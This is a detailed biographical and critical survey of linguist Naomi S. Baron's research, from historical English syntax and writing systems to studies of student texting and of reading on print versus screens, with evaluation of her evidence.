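# Naomi S. Baron: linguist of writing, reading and technology

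## Education and early work on language, 1968 to 1992

Naomi S. Baron (born 1946) is an American linguist, professor emerita at American University in Washington, DC, and the author of eleven books on how people talk, write and read. Linguistics is the study of language, including its structure, its history, how children learn it and how people use it. Journalists and educators now ask Baron about generative AI, software that produces new text, images or code on request, because it raises the question of what people gain by writing for themselves. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use a large language model (LLM), a kind of AI that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Quirk (2023) interviewed her about ChatGPT for Brandeis University's magazine in *Language Is Something Very Personal*, and Children and Screens lists her on its *National Scientific Advisory Board*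 page as an adviser to its work on digital media and childhood. Baron has studied how technology affects language for some thirty years, and she began asking what writing is for well before that.

She earned a BA in English and American literature at Brandeis in 1968 and then a doctorate in linguistics at Stanford. The reference entry *Baron, Naomi S. 1946- (Naomi Susan Baron)* dates the doctorate to 1972, the year she started teaching at Brown University, but other biographical sources give 1973.

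### Why languages change

Baron first encountered historical linguistics in the summer of 1967, at a Linguistic Society of America institute in Ann Arbor, Michigan. In the preface to *Speech, Writing, and Sign*, Baron (1981) recalls that she kept asking why languages change, which she attributes to naïveté. Linguists of the late 1960s were wary of explanations that appeal to purpose, and her question invited one. She continued to ask it, and later also asked why people learn language at all and why they learn it in the particular ways they do.

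Her dissertation put the first question to a small corner of English grammar. Its title was "The Evolution of English Periphrastic Causatives", and she subtitled it "Contributions to a general theory of linguistic variation and change". A periphrastic causative is a construction that expresses causing with a separate verb:

- She made him leave.
- He had his secretary order some coffee.
- The police got him to confess.

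English can also express causation in a single word, such as "enlarge" or "kill". Hollmann (2003) explains in *Synchrony and diachrony of English periphrastic causatives* that the periphrastic kind has a subject and a causing verb, followed by a second noun phrase and an infinitive, and that the second noun phrase names whoever does the leaving, ordering or confessing.

These constructions suit a study of change because the set of causing verbs is small and changed during the period covered by written records. "Have" and "get" joined it during the Middle English period, while "do" and "gar" have since dropped out. Speakers also varied between infinitives with and without "to", and the modern pattern ("made him leave" but "got him to leave") was not complete until about 1800.

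Baron's first book, *Language Acquisition and Historical Change* (1977), grew partly out of her thesis and also covered how children learn language. Children's learning is relevant to historical change because each generation has to build its language anew from what it hears, and linguists have long suspected that some changes start in that process.

Her history of "get" illustrates how she worked. By her account, the verb became causative in steps. Around 1300 writers used it with a place and no object, as in a line about a man who should never "get away". By the middle of the fourteenth century they were putting an object before the place, so that someone could get wild beasts to prison, and "get" now meant causing something to be somewhere. Before 1400 they were also using it with an infinitive. Baron attributed this last step to analogy with causative "have", "make" and "do", which speakers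 already used with an infinitive.

Linguists were still debating this account a quarter of a century later. In 1999 Claire Gronemeyer had proposed that the infinitive grew directly out of phrases with "to" and a noun ("gets souls to God"), first with verbs of state, as in "get another to be bound with me" (1553), and later with verbs of action. Hollmann disputed this order because action verbs appear with causative "get" in texts from about 1386 and shortly before 1400, more than 150 years before Gronemeyer's first verb of state. He admitted that both early examples allow other readings, but called his discussion "to an extent a revindication of Baron's proposal". He kept her analogy and added to the constructions that could have served as models. He replaced her history of "have" with a more gradual one, so her explanation by analogy has held up better for "get" than for "have".

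### Writing as distinct from speech

Brown appointed Baron assistant professor in 1972 and associate professor in 1978. During the 1970s her interest moved from why language changes to what people use it for, a shift she credits to Nikhil Bhattacharya. The two edited a special issue of the journal *Semiotica* in 1979, according to American University's *Naomi Baron* page. The journal covers semiotics, the study of how signs carry meaning, in language and outside it. The field was then new and rather miscellaneous in the United States. In *Who Wants to Be a Discipline?*, Baron describes the first conference of the Semiotic Society of America in October 1976, where literature professors, anthropologists, French teachers, art historians and philosophers each seemed to have a private reason for coming. Some wanted a refuge from home departments that dismissed their work.

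Semiotics allowed her to study kinds of language that most linguists did not study. Two chance encounters also drew her to these subjects. In the Brown bookstore, a colleague pointed out a facsimile of the Codex Nuttall, a Mixtec manuscript made in Mexico before the Spanish conquest, about the eleventh-century ruler 8-Deer Tiger Claw. It looks like a series of pictures, but Mixtec readers could read it as a text. At the Rhode Island School for the Deaf, she watched six- and seven-year-olds who spoke unintelligibly or not at all sign to one another. Western linguists mostly regarded speech as language proper and writing as a copy of it with little theoretical interest. Baron thought they had left out two of the three forms of language, writing and signing.

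*Speech, Writing, and Sign* (1981) came out of an introductory course Baron had taught at Brown for three years. According to the publisher's description, she starts from what people use a language for, rather than from its parts and how they fit together. She expected the uses to explain much of the structure. She treats language as a social tool that both creates and resolves difficulties in communication, and her closing pages give an example of a difficulty it created at a Brown commencement. The president read from a prepared text that a distinguished lawyer had had a long career "at the bar", and the audience, already a little giddy, burst out laughing.

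The chapter on written language in *Speech, Writing, and Sign* begins with the question of what separates writing from pictures. The historian of writing David Diringer required only that signs could set out a simple story in sequence, so he counted picture-writing as true writing. The linguist George Trager also required the signs to represent speech. Most of the field, including Leonard Bloomfield and I. J. Gelb, insisted that they represent the sounds of speech.

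Baron argued against this insistence on sound, first by pointing out that some systems use sound without being writing. In a Yoruba practice from West Africa, a young man could send a girl six cowrie shells, because the word for "six" also means "attracted", and she could send back eight, because "eight" also means "agreeing". These messages depend on puns, but a string of shells would not be called a written language. She also argued that a system can work like writing while using little sound. Her example was the Mixtec Codex Nuttall, which she compared with the Bayeux Tapestry, the embroidered story of the Norman conquest of England. Both show the deeds of rulers in order, but without its Latin captions the tapestry makes sense only to a viewer who already knows the story. The Mixtec painters built names into the figures, so the lady 9-Eagle appears with an eagle's head and nine dots.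 They also used occasional puns. One Mixtec word means both "plain" and "feathers", so a feather mantle could stand for a plain in a place name.

Names were a serious test, because scholars had argued that the need to write them forced scribes to start representing sounds. A picture of a man on a throne could be any king, and cannot easily show that his name is William. Baron replied that this difficulty is specific to European names, whose meanings speakers have forgotten. Anyone can draw the Lakota name Spotted-Elk. Mohawk speakers even called William Penn Onas, their word for a feather quill. How much a script needs sound signs therefore depends on how its users name people and whether they must write about foreigners, so a definition of writing has to take account of the society that uses it.

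Baron sharply criticized Gelb's argument that Maya inscriptions could not be phonetic because scholars knew the Maya languages and still had not deciphered them. She called this "a curious argument, to say the least", since scholars might simply not have deciphered a phonetic script yet. She preferred the work of Linda Schele, who found few signs for sounds on public monuments, which people without schooling had to understand, and many in the books that professional scribes made for one another. Later decipherment proved Gelb wrong by showing that Maya scribes had many signs for syllables.

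Baron then turned to how people use writing. She accepted that writing is at least an approximate transcription of speech, but it leaves out much of what a speaker conveys, and it has its own requirements for structure and style because the reader is absent or unknown. How far writing differs from speech varies. Classical Chinese had a vocabulary and syntax far from anyone's speech, while a missionary's transcription of an unwritten language stays as close to speech as possible. In English, the difference has changed over time. Old English authors wrote in a style clearly different from speech, colloquial writing appeared with Chaucer and the mystery plays, and in contemporary American English, Baron suggested, speech had come to dominate written style.

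Universities were then complaining that their students could not write. Most educators blamed the schools or the students' lack of motivation. Baron proposed another cause, that Americans now used writing for fewer purposes. They telephoned about much of what they had once put in letters, and easier travel let them visit instead of writing. Manners had also grown more informal. A colleague had told her that formality was declining, not literacy, and that people now accepted writing full of false starts and changes of direction. Baron answered that, if so, writing was ceasing to be "a reflective medium", one in which the writer has to anticipate how a reader will respond.

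This is thin evidence for a change across a whole country. Baron drew on essays by the critic George Steiner and the sociologist David Riesman, on general observation and on that one conversation, but collected no numerical data. She did not claim otherwise, and called the last section of *Speech, Writing, and Sign* a "Coda" because she thought it "much too soon to draw conclusions". She describes the book as largely the outline of a research programme.

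More than forty years later, in the Arena interview *Human Writing, Thinking, and the Dangers of AI*, Baron described her work on AI as the culmination of a long fascination with AI itself and with writing as "a form of linguistic representation distinct from speech". She also returned to the worry about writing as a reflective medium, saying that people who hand their writing to generative AI risk losing the power of writing to clarify their thinking.

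### Programming languages and children's talk

Baron was associate dean of the college at Brown from 1981 to 1983. She was also visiting faculty at the Rhode Island School of Design in 1982–83, and she held a visiting chair at Emory University in 1983–84. She spent 1984–85, the year of her Guggenheim fellowship, as a visiting scholar at the University of Texas at Austin. In 1985 she left Brown for a two-year visiting chair at Southwestern University, also in Texas. She was vice president of the Semiotic Society of America in 1985–86 and president in 1986–87.

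Her third book, *Computer Languages: A Guide for the Perplexed* (1986), applied her questions about human language to programming. Waddilove reviewed it in "Computer Languages For The Perplexed" for *Electron User*, a magazine for owners of a British home computer. According to the review, Baron begins by asking whether computer languages are true languages like English and French, then traces their growth and compares their structures, their handling of data and the ways of classifying them. Most of the book describes 22 languages one by one, including the history of who developed each, where and for what purpose. Ada, for instance, came out of the US military's need to control its hardware. Baron had used the same method in her 1981 book, explaining a language by the job its makers wanted done. The method arguably fits programming languages better than human ones, since programming languages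 have makers who can state a purpose. Waddilove warned that the book would not teach anyone to program but recommended it to readers choosing a language to learn. *Library Journal* listed it among the hundred best science and technology books of the year.

In 1987 Baron moved to American University as professor of linguistics, where she returned to the question of how people acquire language. This time she wrote for parents and general readers as well as for linguists. *Pigeon-Birds and Rhyming Words* (1990) is about the role of parents in language learning. She also co-wrote a short educational video on the same theme, *Children Learning Language: How Adults Can Help*. She was interviewed about *Growing Up with Language* (1992) on the public radio programme Fresh Air, whose *Naomi S Baron* page describes the book as a study of how children learn to use language.

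It was her last book on how children learn to talk. In a statement printed with her reference entry, Baron described language acquisition as part of a single field of inquiry that also included computers, language in its social context, writing systems and higher education. As an example of how these subjects overlap, she cited her study of how computers affect written and spoken language.

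## American University and the study of email, messaging and mobile phones, 1987 to 2010

Baron spent much of her first decade at American University in administration. She was associate dean for undergraduate affairs from 1987 to 1992 and associate dean for curriculum and faculty development from 1992 to 1994, and she chaired the department of language and foreign studies from 1996 to 2000. She also directed the programme for teachers of English to speakers of other languages. According to Arena, she helped organize the university's application for a chapter of Phi Beta Kappa, the American honour society for the liberal arts and sciences, which opened there in 1994. American University lists her as the chapter's president from 1998 to 2000 and as the honours programme's Professor of the Year in 2006.

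Baron was interested in computers and language before she joined American University. In 1984, when few people outside universities and research laboratories had email, she published an article on computer-mediated communication, or communication between people through networked devices. She suggested that a medium with enough prestige can shape others, so habits people picked up at the keyboard might change the accepted standards for speech and ordinary writing. When she later counted the novelties in what students typed, she found far fewer than she had expected.

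### *Alphabet to Email*

*Alphabet to Email* (2000) covers roughly 1,200 years of written English. In Baron's account, writing moved away from speech and then back towards it. In the Middle Ages and the Renaissance, people wrote many texts to be spoken aloud. Preachers read from the Bible, orators memorized speeches and playwrights wrote for the stage rather than for print. Spelling was loose, and Shakespeare spelled his own name at least six ways. As printing and literacy spread, writing became a separate form of English with its own conventions. Baron and Ling (2011), in *Necessary Smileys & Useless Periods*, explain that early punctuation marks showed a person reading aloud where to breathe and for how long. Once people read silently, the marks came to show how a sentence was built.

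Baron placed writing's return towards speech in the second half of the twentieth century, when American schools turned from rote learning to creativity and many advised writing teachers to attend to content more than mechanics. Manners were also growing less formal. In 1981 she had looked outside the schools for the cause of bad student writing, but they were now a large part of her explanation. Written English was already becoming more like talk when email reached the public. She thought email had no settled style of its own and was coming to resemble speech. She also cited 25 years of research in which people answered questions about themselves more fully and accurately to a computer than on paper or to an interviewer, especially on sensitive subjects, which may help explain why people are so candid in email.

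Reviewers disagreed about the book. Kevin Jackson, quoted in the reference entry *Baron, Naomi S. 1946- (Naomi Susan Baron)*, criticized Baron's own English in the London *Times* but conceded that "a good deal of the book is adequately interesting". *Publishers Weekly* called it "thorough, yet not in the least pedantic", and the English-Speaking Union highly commended it in its 2000 book award competition.

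### Instant messages and texts

Instant messaging (IM) let two people who were both logged on type to each other in short turns. By the early 2000s, newspapers were reporting that teenagers' messages, full of abbreviations and smiley faces, were ruining their English, but almost no one had checked whether this was true. In *See you Online*, Baron (2004) examined 11,718 words from American college students' IM conversations.

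Baron found 31 abbreviations specific to electronic communication, such as "cya" for "see you", 90 acronyms, of which 76 were "lol" (laughing out loud), and 49 emoticons, mostly smileys. Only 171 words, about 1.5 percent, were misspelled, and more than a third of those errors were missing apostrophes. The students used contractions such as "don't" about two-thirds of the time and otherwise typed the full words. Baron told Live Science, in *Study: Instant Messaging is Surprisingly Formal*, that press coverage had led her to expect messages full of acronyms and abbreviations. She suggested that college students care less than younger teenagers about seeming hip to their friends.

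That explanation implied that teenagers' messages would look different, but later evidence went against it. In 2008 Tagliamonte and Denis, whose work Baron and Ling cite, reported similarly few shortenings in over a million words of instant messages by 72 teenagers. Baron's main finding therefore held up well in a far larger sample, and in the age group that had caused the alarm.

Among the students whose instant messages Baron studied, women used more emoticons than men and were significantly more likely to type full forms instead of contractions. Pairs of women also took about twice as long as pairs of men to end a conversation, measured in either turns or minutes. Baron then looked at where students split a single turn into several messages, as when someone sends "I was going to call" and then "but my phone died". The linguist Wallace Chafe had shown that people speak in short bursts,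 each with its own intonation, so Baron could ask whether the breaks in IM fell at similar places. She reported in *Discourse Structures in Instant Messaging* that they tended to in conversations between men, which made these more like speech, while conversations between women were more like traditional writing.

She next worked with Rich Ling, a mobile phone researcher, to study texting, which was still fairly new among American students. In *Text Messaging and IM*, Baron and Ling (2007) compared the length, emoticons, shortenings and punctuation of students' texts and instant messages. The texts came from 22 women at a large public university in the Midwest, who in autumn 2005 copied every text they sent in 24 hours into a paper diary, for a total of 191 messages. Baron and Ling admitted that students copying by hand might leave messages out or tidy the punctuation.

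Most sentences in the texts (61 percent) had no punctuation at all, but the writers were not leaving it out at random:

- They put a closing mark on 54 percent of sentences inside a message but on only 29 percent of those at the end, where sending the message already shows that the writer has finished.
- They put a question mark on 73 percent of questions, but a full stop or exclamation mark on only 30 percent of other sentences. A question mark asks for a reply, so leaving it out costs more.
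- They used 29 ellipses, four-fifths of them in place of a full stop.

The students followed texting conventions that no one had taught them. In 2009 other researchers working with Ling held focus groups with 75 teenagers aged 12 to 18. Some of the girls said a full stop at the end of a text sounded abrupt or angry, so they added "haha", an exclamation mark or a smiley. Boys said that sending smileys was "not a guy thing". This evidence is self-reported, and it does not match the diaries, in which 22 women used only two emoticons in 336 sentences. Baron and Ling thought the difference might come from age or the four years between the studies.

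How rare the shortenings look depends on what a researcher counts. In ASCD's *Are Digital Media Changing Language*, an article for educators, Baron describes the texts as having "a few more" shortenings than IM, with 47 abbreviations in 1,473 words. This is about 3 percent of the words, compared with roughly 1 percent in IM even when acronyms are included. Writers had good reason to abbreviate on the phones of the time, because a text could hold only 160 characters and many letters took several key presses. *An Analysis of Language in University Students' Text Messages* counted every nonstandard spelling in 936 messages, including missing capital letters, and found that they made up 25 percent of word content. Both figures are compatible with Baron's view that students were not writing in a secret code, but they make her "hardly overwhelming" sound a little too reassuring about texting.

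Baron concluded that messaging was doing little damage to English. Her counts partly support this, since they show that students' messages were closer to ordinary English than the newspapers supposed. But they cannot show how those students wrote essays, and for that she relied on other people's research. A study by the Pew Internet and American Life Project found that school students knew which kind of language suited which occasion, and a British study by Plester and Wood found that young children who used more text abbreviations tended to have better traditional literacy skills. The British result is a correlation, so the better readers may simply have been more inventive texters.

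### Mobile phones in several countries

Baron went to Sweden on a Fulbright fellowship in autumn 2007 and began comparing how students in different countries used mobile phones. She surveyed university students in Sweden, the United States and Italy and then held focus groups. Baron (2008) reported in *Control Freaks* that between 68 and 73 percent of students in each country rated this reason for texting instead of calling as very or somewhat important: "I want to make my message short, and talking takes too long." In the focus groups, students said that texting let them avoid pleasantries and the risk of a real conversation. In her article for ASCD, Baron wrote only that "more than one-third" called keeping the message short an important reason, perhaps counting only those who rated it very important.

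She also edited a group of articles on Sweden, Estonia, the United States and Japan for the journal *New Media & Society* in 2010. One compared people aged 18 to 24 in Sweden, a long-standing democracy, with their peers in Estonia, which had moved from a state-controlled to a market economy after Soviet rule. Phones were about equally common among young people in both countries, but the balance between texting and calling differed. Young Swedes texted more than they called, as did young people in Japan and even in the United States.

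In another study, Baron (2011) asked students in five countries what they liked most and least about having a mobile phone. In every country the answer to both questions was communication, because students enjoyed being able to reach other people but felt trapped by always being reachable. They worried more about depending on their phones in countries where they used them more. Baron attributed some national differences to the technology available and others to culture. All these samples were of students, so they represent educated young people in each country better than the population as a whole.

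### *Always On*

*Always On: Language in an Online and Mobile World* (2008) brought the messaging and phone studies together for general readers. American University lists the book as winner of the English-Speaking Union's Duke of Edinburgh English Language Book Award for 2008, but the publisher, Oxford University Press, called it a joint winner. The newspaper columnist William Safire chose it as the "most influential and seminal language book of the year".

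Baron came to think that messaging affected language mainly through the control it gives people over their conversations. She compared this control to a radio's volume knob, which people turn up when they check their email or make themselves available on IM, and down when they ignore a call or block someone. One student she interviewed blocked his mother whenever he posted a raunchy away message, the note that tells contacts a user is not at the computer, and unblocked her a day or so later. In autumn 2002 Baron's students had collected such messages from their contacts. Some invited conversation ("Please disturb me") and others screened out callers ("Sleeping"). Students also read them to keep up with old school friends they did not want to contact. In one of her phone studies, 13 percent of American students said that at least once a month they pretended to be on a call to avoid talking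 to someone they knew.

Greiffenstern (2008), in *Sociolinguistics*, a review for linguists, doubted that any of this was new. People have always left letters unanswered and ignored acquaintances in the street, and Baron herself gives examples. Baron claimed that the new devices offer many more ways to avoid people. That seems likely, but her studies have no earlier measurements for comparison. They show that students use phones to avoid people, but not that students avoid people more than their parents did.

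Multitasking also gave people control over their communication, because a person in several conversations decides which one to answer first. In *Adjusting the volume*, Baron (2008) considered both cognitive multitasking, which can harm performance when two tasks are similar, and social multitasking. She surveyed undergraduates online in autumn 2004. While instant messaging, they also surfed the web, wrote papers, ate and talked to people in the room, and some held up to 12 IM conversations at once. Students in focus groups said that having just one IM conversation, and doing nothing else, would feel odd. The survey showed how common multitasking was among these students, but it did not test how well they did any of the tasks.

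Baron worried most about personal relationships. People can end a romance by text without facing the other person, and a birthday greeting on Facebook takes no real contact. Students in the United States and in "family-friendly Italy" told her they let calls ring because "It's only Mom". She feared that people would lose practice at small talk and at being available when they would rather not be, and that they would have many slight acquaintances and fewer close friends. Her evidence for these concerns is mostly interviews and anecdotes. She asked readers to treat her student studies as pilot tests, and thought it was probably too soon to understand the full effects.

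In a chapter called "Gresham's Ghost", named after the rule that bad money drives out good, Baron asks whether the mass of quick writing people now produce might drive out careful writing. She does not mainly blame computers. In the book she calls electronic language "at most a very minor dialect variation" and dismisses as "simply poppycock" the idea that everyone under 25 knows a whole new language. Greiffenstern pointed out that Baron had changed her mind since 1984 and found both positions plausible. She also thought Baron had neglected the many new words and metaphors that computers had brought into English.

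Baron did see a deeper change in people's attitude to rules, an indifference to whether language is consistent, which she named "linguistic whateverism". Her whateverist writes "may" one day and "can" the next and sees no reason to choose. She did not mean breaking schoolbook rules such as the ban on ending a sentence with a preposition. She traced the attitude to the 1960s, when teachers began to value self-expression and tolerance of other dialects over correctness, and she thought that computers had only amplified it. Her evidence was thin. Every year she asked graduate students whether it mattered if English kept "may" apart from "can", and many could not see why anyone should care. She also cited a book-jacket blurb in which the environmentalist Bill McKibben told readers to find "a friend" and tell "them" about the book. That is a poor example, because English writers have used "they"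 for one person for centuries. The missing apostrophes in students' texts fit her idea better, but small keypads would also explain them.

Baron did not expect indifference to correctness to last, because concern for it had come and gone before. She told ASCD's readers that if teachers insisted on precise writing, their students would generally follow.

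## Reading in print and on screens, 2010 to 2022

After *Always On*, Baron turned from how people write with new technology to how they read with it. Universities were replacing printed books with digital ones without knowing whether students would learn as much from them. "Cost considerations were often driving pedagogical choices," she told Stoltzfus (2016), in *K-12 Reading in the Digital Age*. She told Higher Ed Dive, a trade news site, that universities assumed students wanted digital texts. She was already checking that assumption in 2012, according to American University's *Comparing Reading Onscreen and in Hard Copy*. In her pilot surveys, students overwhelmingly wanted hard copy for study and pleasure.

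Baron developed the project as a visiting scholar at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences in 2012–13, where she spent three separate months working with four other scholars of new media language. In 2013 American University gave her its Betty T. Bennett award for faculty who combine scholarship with administration, and she directed its Center for Teaching, Research, and Learning for six years. In 2017 she was a Fulbright Specialist at the Catholic University of Louvain in Belgium. She retired in 2018 and held visiting posts that year at the National Reading Centre in Stavanger, Norway, and in 2019 at the University of Zurich.

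### The survey of 429 students

Baron, Calixte and Havewala surveyed 429 students in the United States, Japan, Germany, Slovakia and India between 2013 and 2015, and reported the results in *The persistence of print among university students* (2017). They used a convenience sample. Baron explains in the education magazine *Phi Delta Kappan* that the students either attended classes her colleagues taught or were classmates of one of her research assistants. The students were aged 18 to 26, with an average age of 21, and about two-thirds were women.

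The first set of questions asked about reading habits:

- Students said they spent about two-thirds of their reading time on print. The Japanese students read the most on screen.
- More than four-fifths would choose print if it cost the same as digital. For schoolwork the share was 87 percent.
- Among students who reread texts, six in ten were more likely to do so in print and fewer than two in ten on screen.
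- For long texts, 86 percent preferred print for schoolwork and 78 percent for pleasure. For short texts their preferences were mixed.
- Across the five countries, 67 percent said they were likely to multitask when reading on screen and 41 percent when reading print. In the United States the figures were 85 and 26 percent.
- Nearly 92 percent said they concentrated best in print, when the other choices were a computer, a tablet, an e-reader and a mobile phone.

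Students then wrote what they liked most and least about each medium. More than 40 percent named convenience as the best thing about screens, and almost half complained of eyestrain. Nearly 43 percent of the American students' complaints about screen reading concerned distraction or poor concentration. Several students called print boring, and one in an earlier pilot study disliked it because "it takes me longer because I read more carefully". Baron has quoted that complaint repeatedly because it suggests that some students read print more carefully and resent the effort.

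The press soon misreported the 92 percent figure. Robb's (2015) interview with Baron for the *New Republic*, *92 Percent of College Students Prefer Reading Print Books to E-Readers*, has the mistake in its headline, although Robb correctly wrote in the article that 92 percent could concentrate best in hard copy. The *Los Angeles Times* repeated the error in both the headline and text of *92% of college students prefer print books to e-books, study finds* (2016). An earlier survey result may have added to the confusion. *The New Atlantis* quotes an article in which Baron reported that 92 percent of her American, German and Japanese students would choose hard copy for a long text.

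The headlines correctly reported that students preferred print, but they left out the main condition. Baron had asked which medium students would choose if the cost were the same, and for many of them the costs differed. A student who concentrates best in print may still buy the e-book because it is cheaper.

### *Words Onscreen* and the evidence on comprehension

Baron published *Words Onscreen: The Fate of Reading in a Digital World* in 2015, while she was still collecting survey data. She thought screens suited light reading and texts nobody would want to reread or think over, and that print was nearly always better for "deep reading". She also distinguished reading a book from using it. When she opened a library book online, she found the reference she needed and left, but with a printed copy she would probably have read whole paragraphs or chapters. Students did something similar when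 they searched an assigned text for a keyword and skipped the rest. She worried that such habits would change what people meant by reading, from understanding a text to finding information in it.

Baron did not yet claim that students understood print better. When Robb asked whether students remembered more of what they read in print, she said that scores on standard comprehension tests were about the same in both media. She doubted that these tests measured what mattered, such as whether a reader had stayed up until three in the morning with a book or cried over it. In 2017 she still wrote in *Phi Delta Kappan* that "in nearly all cases" researchers had found essentially no difference between the two.

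By then she objected more specifically that most participants in the tests were college students taking part for money or course credit, who tend to read carefully whatever the medium. Differences between print and screen appeared when researchers changed the conditions. In a 2011 experiment by Ackerman and Goldsmith, participants who could decide how long to read spent less time on the screen version and scored lower. Kaufman and Flanagan found in 2016 that print readers did better on abstract questions that required inference, while screen readers did better on concrete ones.

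Soon afterwards, researchers began to publish meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, and these favoured print. Delgado and colleagues found in 2018 that people understood texts better on paper. They also found that this advantage had grown since 2000, according to NCM's *The advantages of print vs. digital reading* (2018), even though students had become more used to screens. Education Week (2019) reported that a meta-analysis by Virginia Clinton had also found a negative effect of screens on reading performance.

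Baron changed her account accordingly in *How We Read Now* (2021) and in *Medium Matters for Reading*, a report for schools that draws on the book. In the report, she writes that students usually do better with print when texts are longer than about 500 words, when questions require abstraction or inference, and when answers need more detail than the main points. She had long suspected that ordinary tests were missing something, so the new evidence moved her towards a view she already favoured.

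The evidence for these three claims is uneven. A 2017 review by Singer and Alexander supports the claim about length, but Delgado and colleagues found that the print advantage was no greater for texts of 1,000 words or more than for shorter ones. Baron cites their meta-analysis without mentioning this result. For inference and for detail she cites one experiment each, although another study she describes also found that students preparing for an exam integrated several documents better in print. Her claim about detail appears to conflict with Education Week's *Kids Understand More From Books Than Screens* (2023), which says in its account of *How We Read Now* that readers find specific, concrete details more easily on screen. Both can be true, because the experiment behind her claim compared a text's main idea with its further key points, which need not be concrete facts.

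There is better evidence that the kind of text matters. Delgado and Clinton both found a larger print advantage for informational texts than for stories, and a 2022 meta-analysis by Schwabe and colleagues found that readers understood stories about equally well in either medium. Baron also makes this distinction and notes that most school reading is informational.

Newer research suggests that print's advantage is real but small. *Reading comprehension on handheld devices vs. on paper*, a meta-analysis by Salmerón, Altamura and colleagues (2023; final version 2024), compared print with tablets and e-readers. Print readers scored about a tenth of a standard deviation higher, whether the studies tested different people in each medium (g = −0.113) or the same people in both (g = −0.103; negative values favor print). A difference of this size would put the average screen reader at roughly the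 46th percentile of print readers. Individual studies can easily miss so small an effect. In 2025, *An investigation of the effects of different text formats* found no difference between printed and on-screen textbook passages among pupils aged 11 and 12.

The effect may still matter to a school system that gives millions of pupils digital books, but a parent can't infer much about one child from an effect this small. *Medium Matters for Reading* gives teachers little sense of this, because Baron mostly reports which medium did better without saying by how much.

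Baron names no sponsor in the report, which she wrote around 2021. One copy is in a web folder labelled "bmi", which probably stands for the Book Manufacturers' Institute, a trade association of American companies that make books. The association would have an interest in print, but the label doesn't prove that it commissioned or paid for the report. Other companies profit from digital texts. The Education Hub, a New Zealand organization that drew on a webinar by Baron for its advice to teachers, points out that academic publishers are among those pressing schools to use them.

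### Overconfidence and shallow reading

Baron explains print's advantage in two ways. Some of it may come from paper itself, because readers can remember where a passage appeared, such as near the top of a right-hand page about halfway through the book. A scrolling screen lacks these landmarks. The rest may come from how people approach a screen. For this explanation she relies on research into calibration, which is how closely readers' estimates of their own comprehension match their test scores.

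In a calibration study, students read a passage and estimate their score on a test, either before or after taking it, and researchers compare the estimate with the actual score. In the early studies, most participants thought they had done better with print, though their scores were often similar. In later studies, students from the fifth grade to college were more likely to overestimate their scores after reading on screen. The researchers suggest that students expect screen reading to be easy, so they make less effort.

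Baron connects this with a 1984 experiment in which the psychologist Gavriel Salomon compared television with print. Sixth-graders expected a television film to take less effort than a comparable text and thought they would do better with it, but they did better with the text.

The shallowing hypothesis offers a reason why students might now treat screens as those children treated television. According to this hypothesis, habits of quick, casual screen use carry over to all reading on screens and make it less careful. In her Vienna talk *Snapchat for the Mind*, Baron (2022) compared the result to Snapchat, the app whose messages disappear soon after the recipient opens them. She suggested that students read for the moment and then forget the content.

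The hypothesis fits the finding that print's advantage has grown, but other predictions from it have had less support. Teenagers use social media more than younger children do, so screens should harm their reading more. Salmerón and colleagues found no such pattern in earlier meta-analyses. In one, which covered texts in Turkish, the disadvantage of screens was about twice as large in the fourth grade as in the fifth and sixth. In some comparisons in their own meta-analysis, the disadvantage was larger for undergraduates than for schoolchildren, which gave the hypothesis some support. The hypothesis also suggests that interest in the topic might overcome a careless approach to screens, but experiments with undergraduates have not found that it does.

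Altamura, Vargas and Salmerón (2023), in *Do New Forms of Reading Pay Off*, combined studies of leisure reading and comprehension to test whether people who do more casual reading on screens understand texts less well. The studies covered 469,564 people and showed a correlation of only .055, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one, according to Education Research Report's *The Relationship Between Leisure Digital Reading Habits and Text Comprehension* (2025). Leisure reading in print has a much stronger positive link with comprehension. The relationship for digital reading was slightly negative among younger pupils and slightly positive among older students, again the reverse of what teenagers' heavier social media use would suggest. These correlations suggest that casual screen reading does less for comprehension than reading books, but they do not show that it does general harm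 or how anyone reads a particular assignment.

### What students' own reports can show

Baron's surveys record what people say about their own habits and abilities, and students may be wrong about how they learn. In *Do students learn as much when they read digitally*, published in The Conversation, Baron accepted that "student perceptions are not the same thing as measurable learning outcomes" and that her survey had not measured learning. She compared her questions to the medical history a doctor takes alongside a physical examination and laboratory tests. In *Medium Matters for Reading*, she added that a short test cannot show how students read a long text at home, and that students of different ages and countries keep giving similar answers.

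The comparison with a medical history is fair, but doctors also check what patients tell them. Calibration research gives a reason to check students' reports too, because students who overestimate their comprehension on screen may also misjudge their concentration. Their answers also seem to conflict, since they expect to score higher after reading on screen but say they learn better from print. Baron attributed this to the difference between predicting a score on one test and judging learning over time. She acknowledged that the two findings came from different groups of students, and predicted that future research would find many individual students who held both beliefs.

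Mizrachi and colleagues (2018), in *Academic reading format preferences and behaviors among university students worldwide*, surveyed 10,293 students and, like Baron, found that most preferred print for academic reading and reported better focus and retention with it. The students' country made little or no difference. This makes it unlikely that Baron's convenience sample was made up of students who were unusually fond of print, though the larger survey also relies on self-reports.

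From 2019 Baron surveyed secondary pupils with Kim Tyo-Dickerson, Frank Hakemulder and Anne Mangen, a Norwegian reading researcher. At the International School of Stavanger, 85 percent of 212 pupils said it was easiest to concentrate when reading in print. At the International School of Amsterdam, the researchers surveyed 118 pupils in spring 2021 and 532 that autumn. In the autumn they asked about print and screens separately, and asked students at American University similar questions.

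| Autumn 2021 answers | Amsterdam pupils: print | Amsterdam pupils: screen | American University students: print | American University students: screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to concentrate | 68% | 28% | 74% | 34% |
| Easy to understand | 64% | 48% | 63% | 51% |
| Often multitask | 10% | 39% | 6% | 40% |
| Reading is boring | 20% | 31% | 66% | 46% |

The gap is much smaller for understanding than for concentration, so the well-known 92 percent figure is a poor measure of how much better students think they understand print. Surprisingly, two-thirds of the university students called print boring, though most found it easy to concentrate on. Their percentages would fit a group as small as 35, so their answers deserve less weight than the pupils' answers. Baron wondered whether the very low figure for multitasking with print was "wishful thinking".

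### Audio, video and advice to schools

*How We Read Now* extends the comparison to audiobooks, podcasts and video. According to the Washington Independent Review of Books, Baron concentrates on "reading to learn", meaning what readers retain and whether they can analyse the ideas and draw conclusions. She found fewer studies of audio than of screens, but most of those with students from middle school to college favoured written text. Readers can set their own pace, look back, write notes, and see paragraphs and headings. Listeners' minds also wander more. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly interrupted participants to ask what they were thinking about. Participants' minds wandered least when they read the text aloud.

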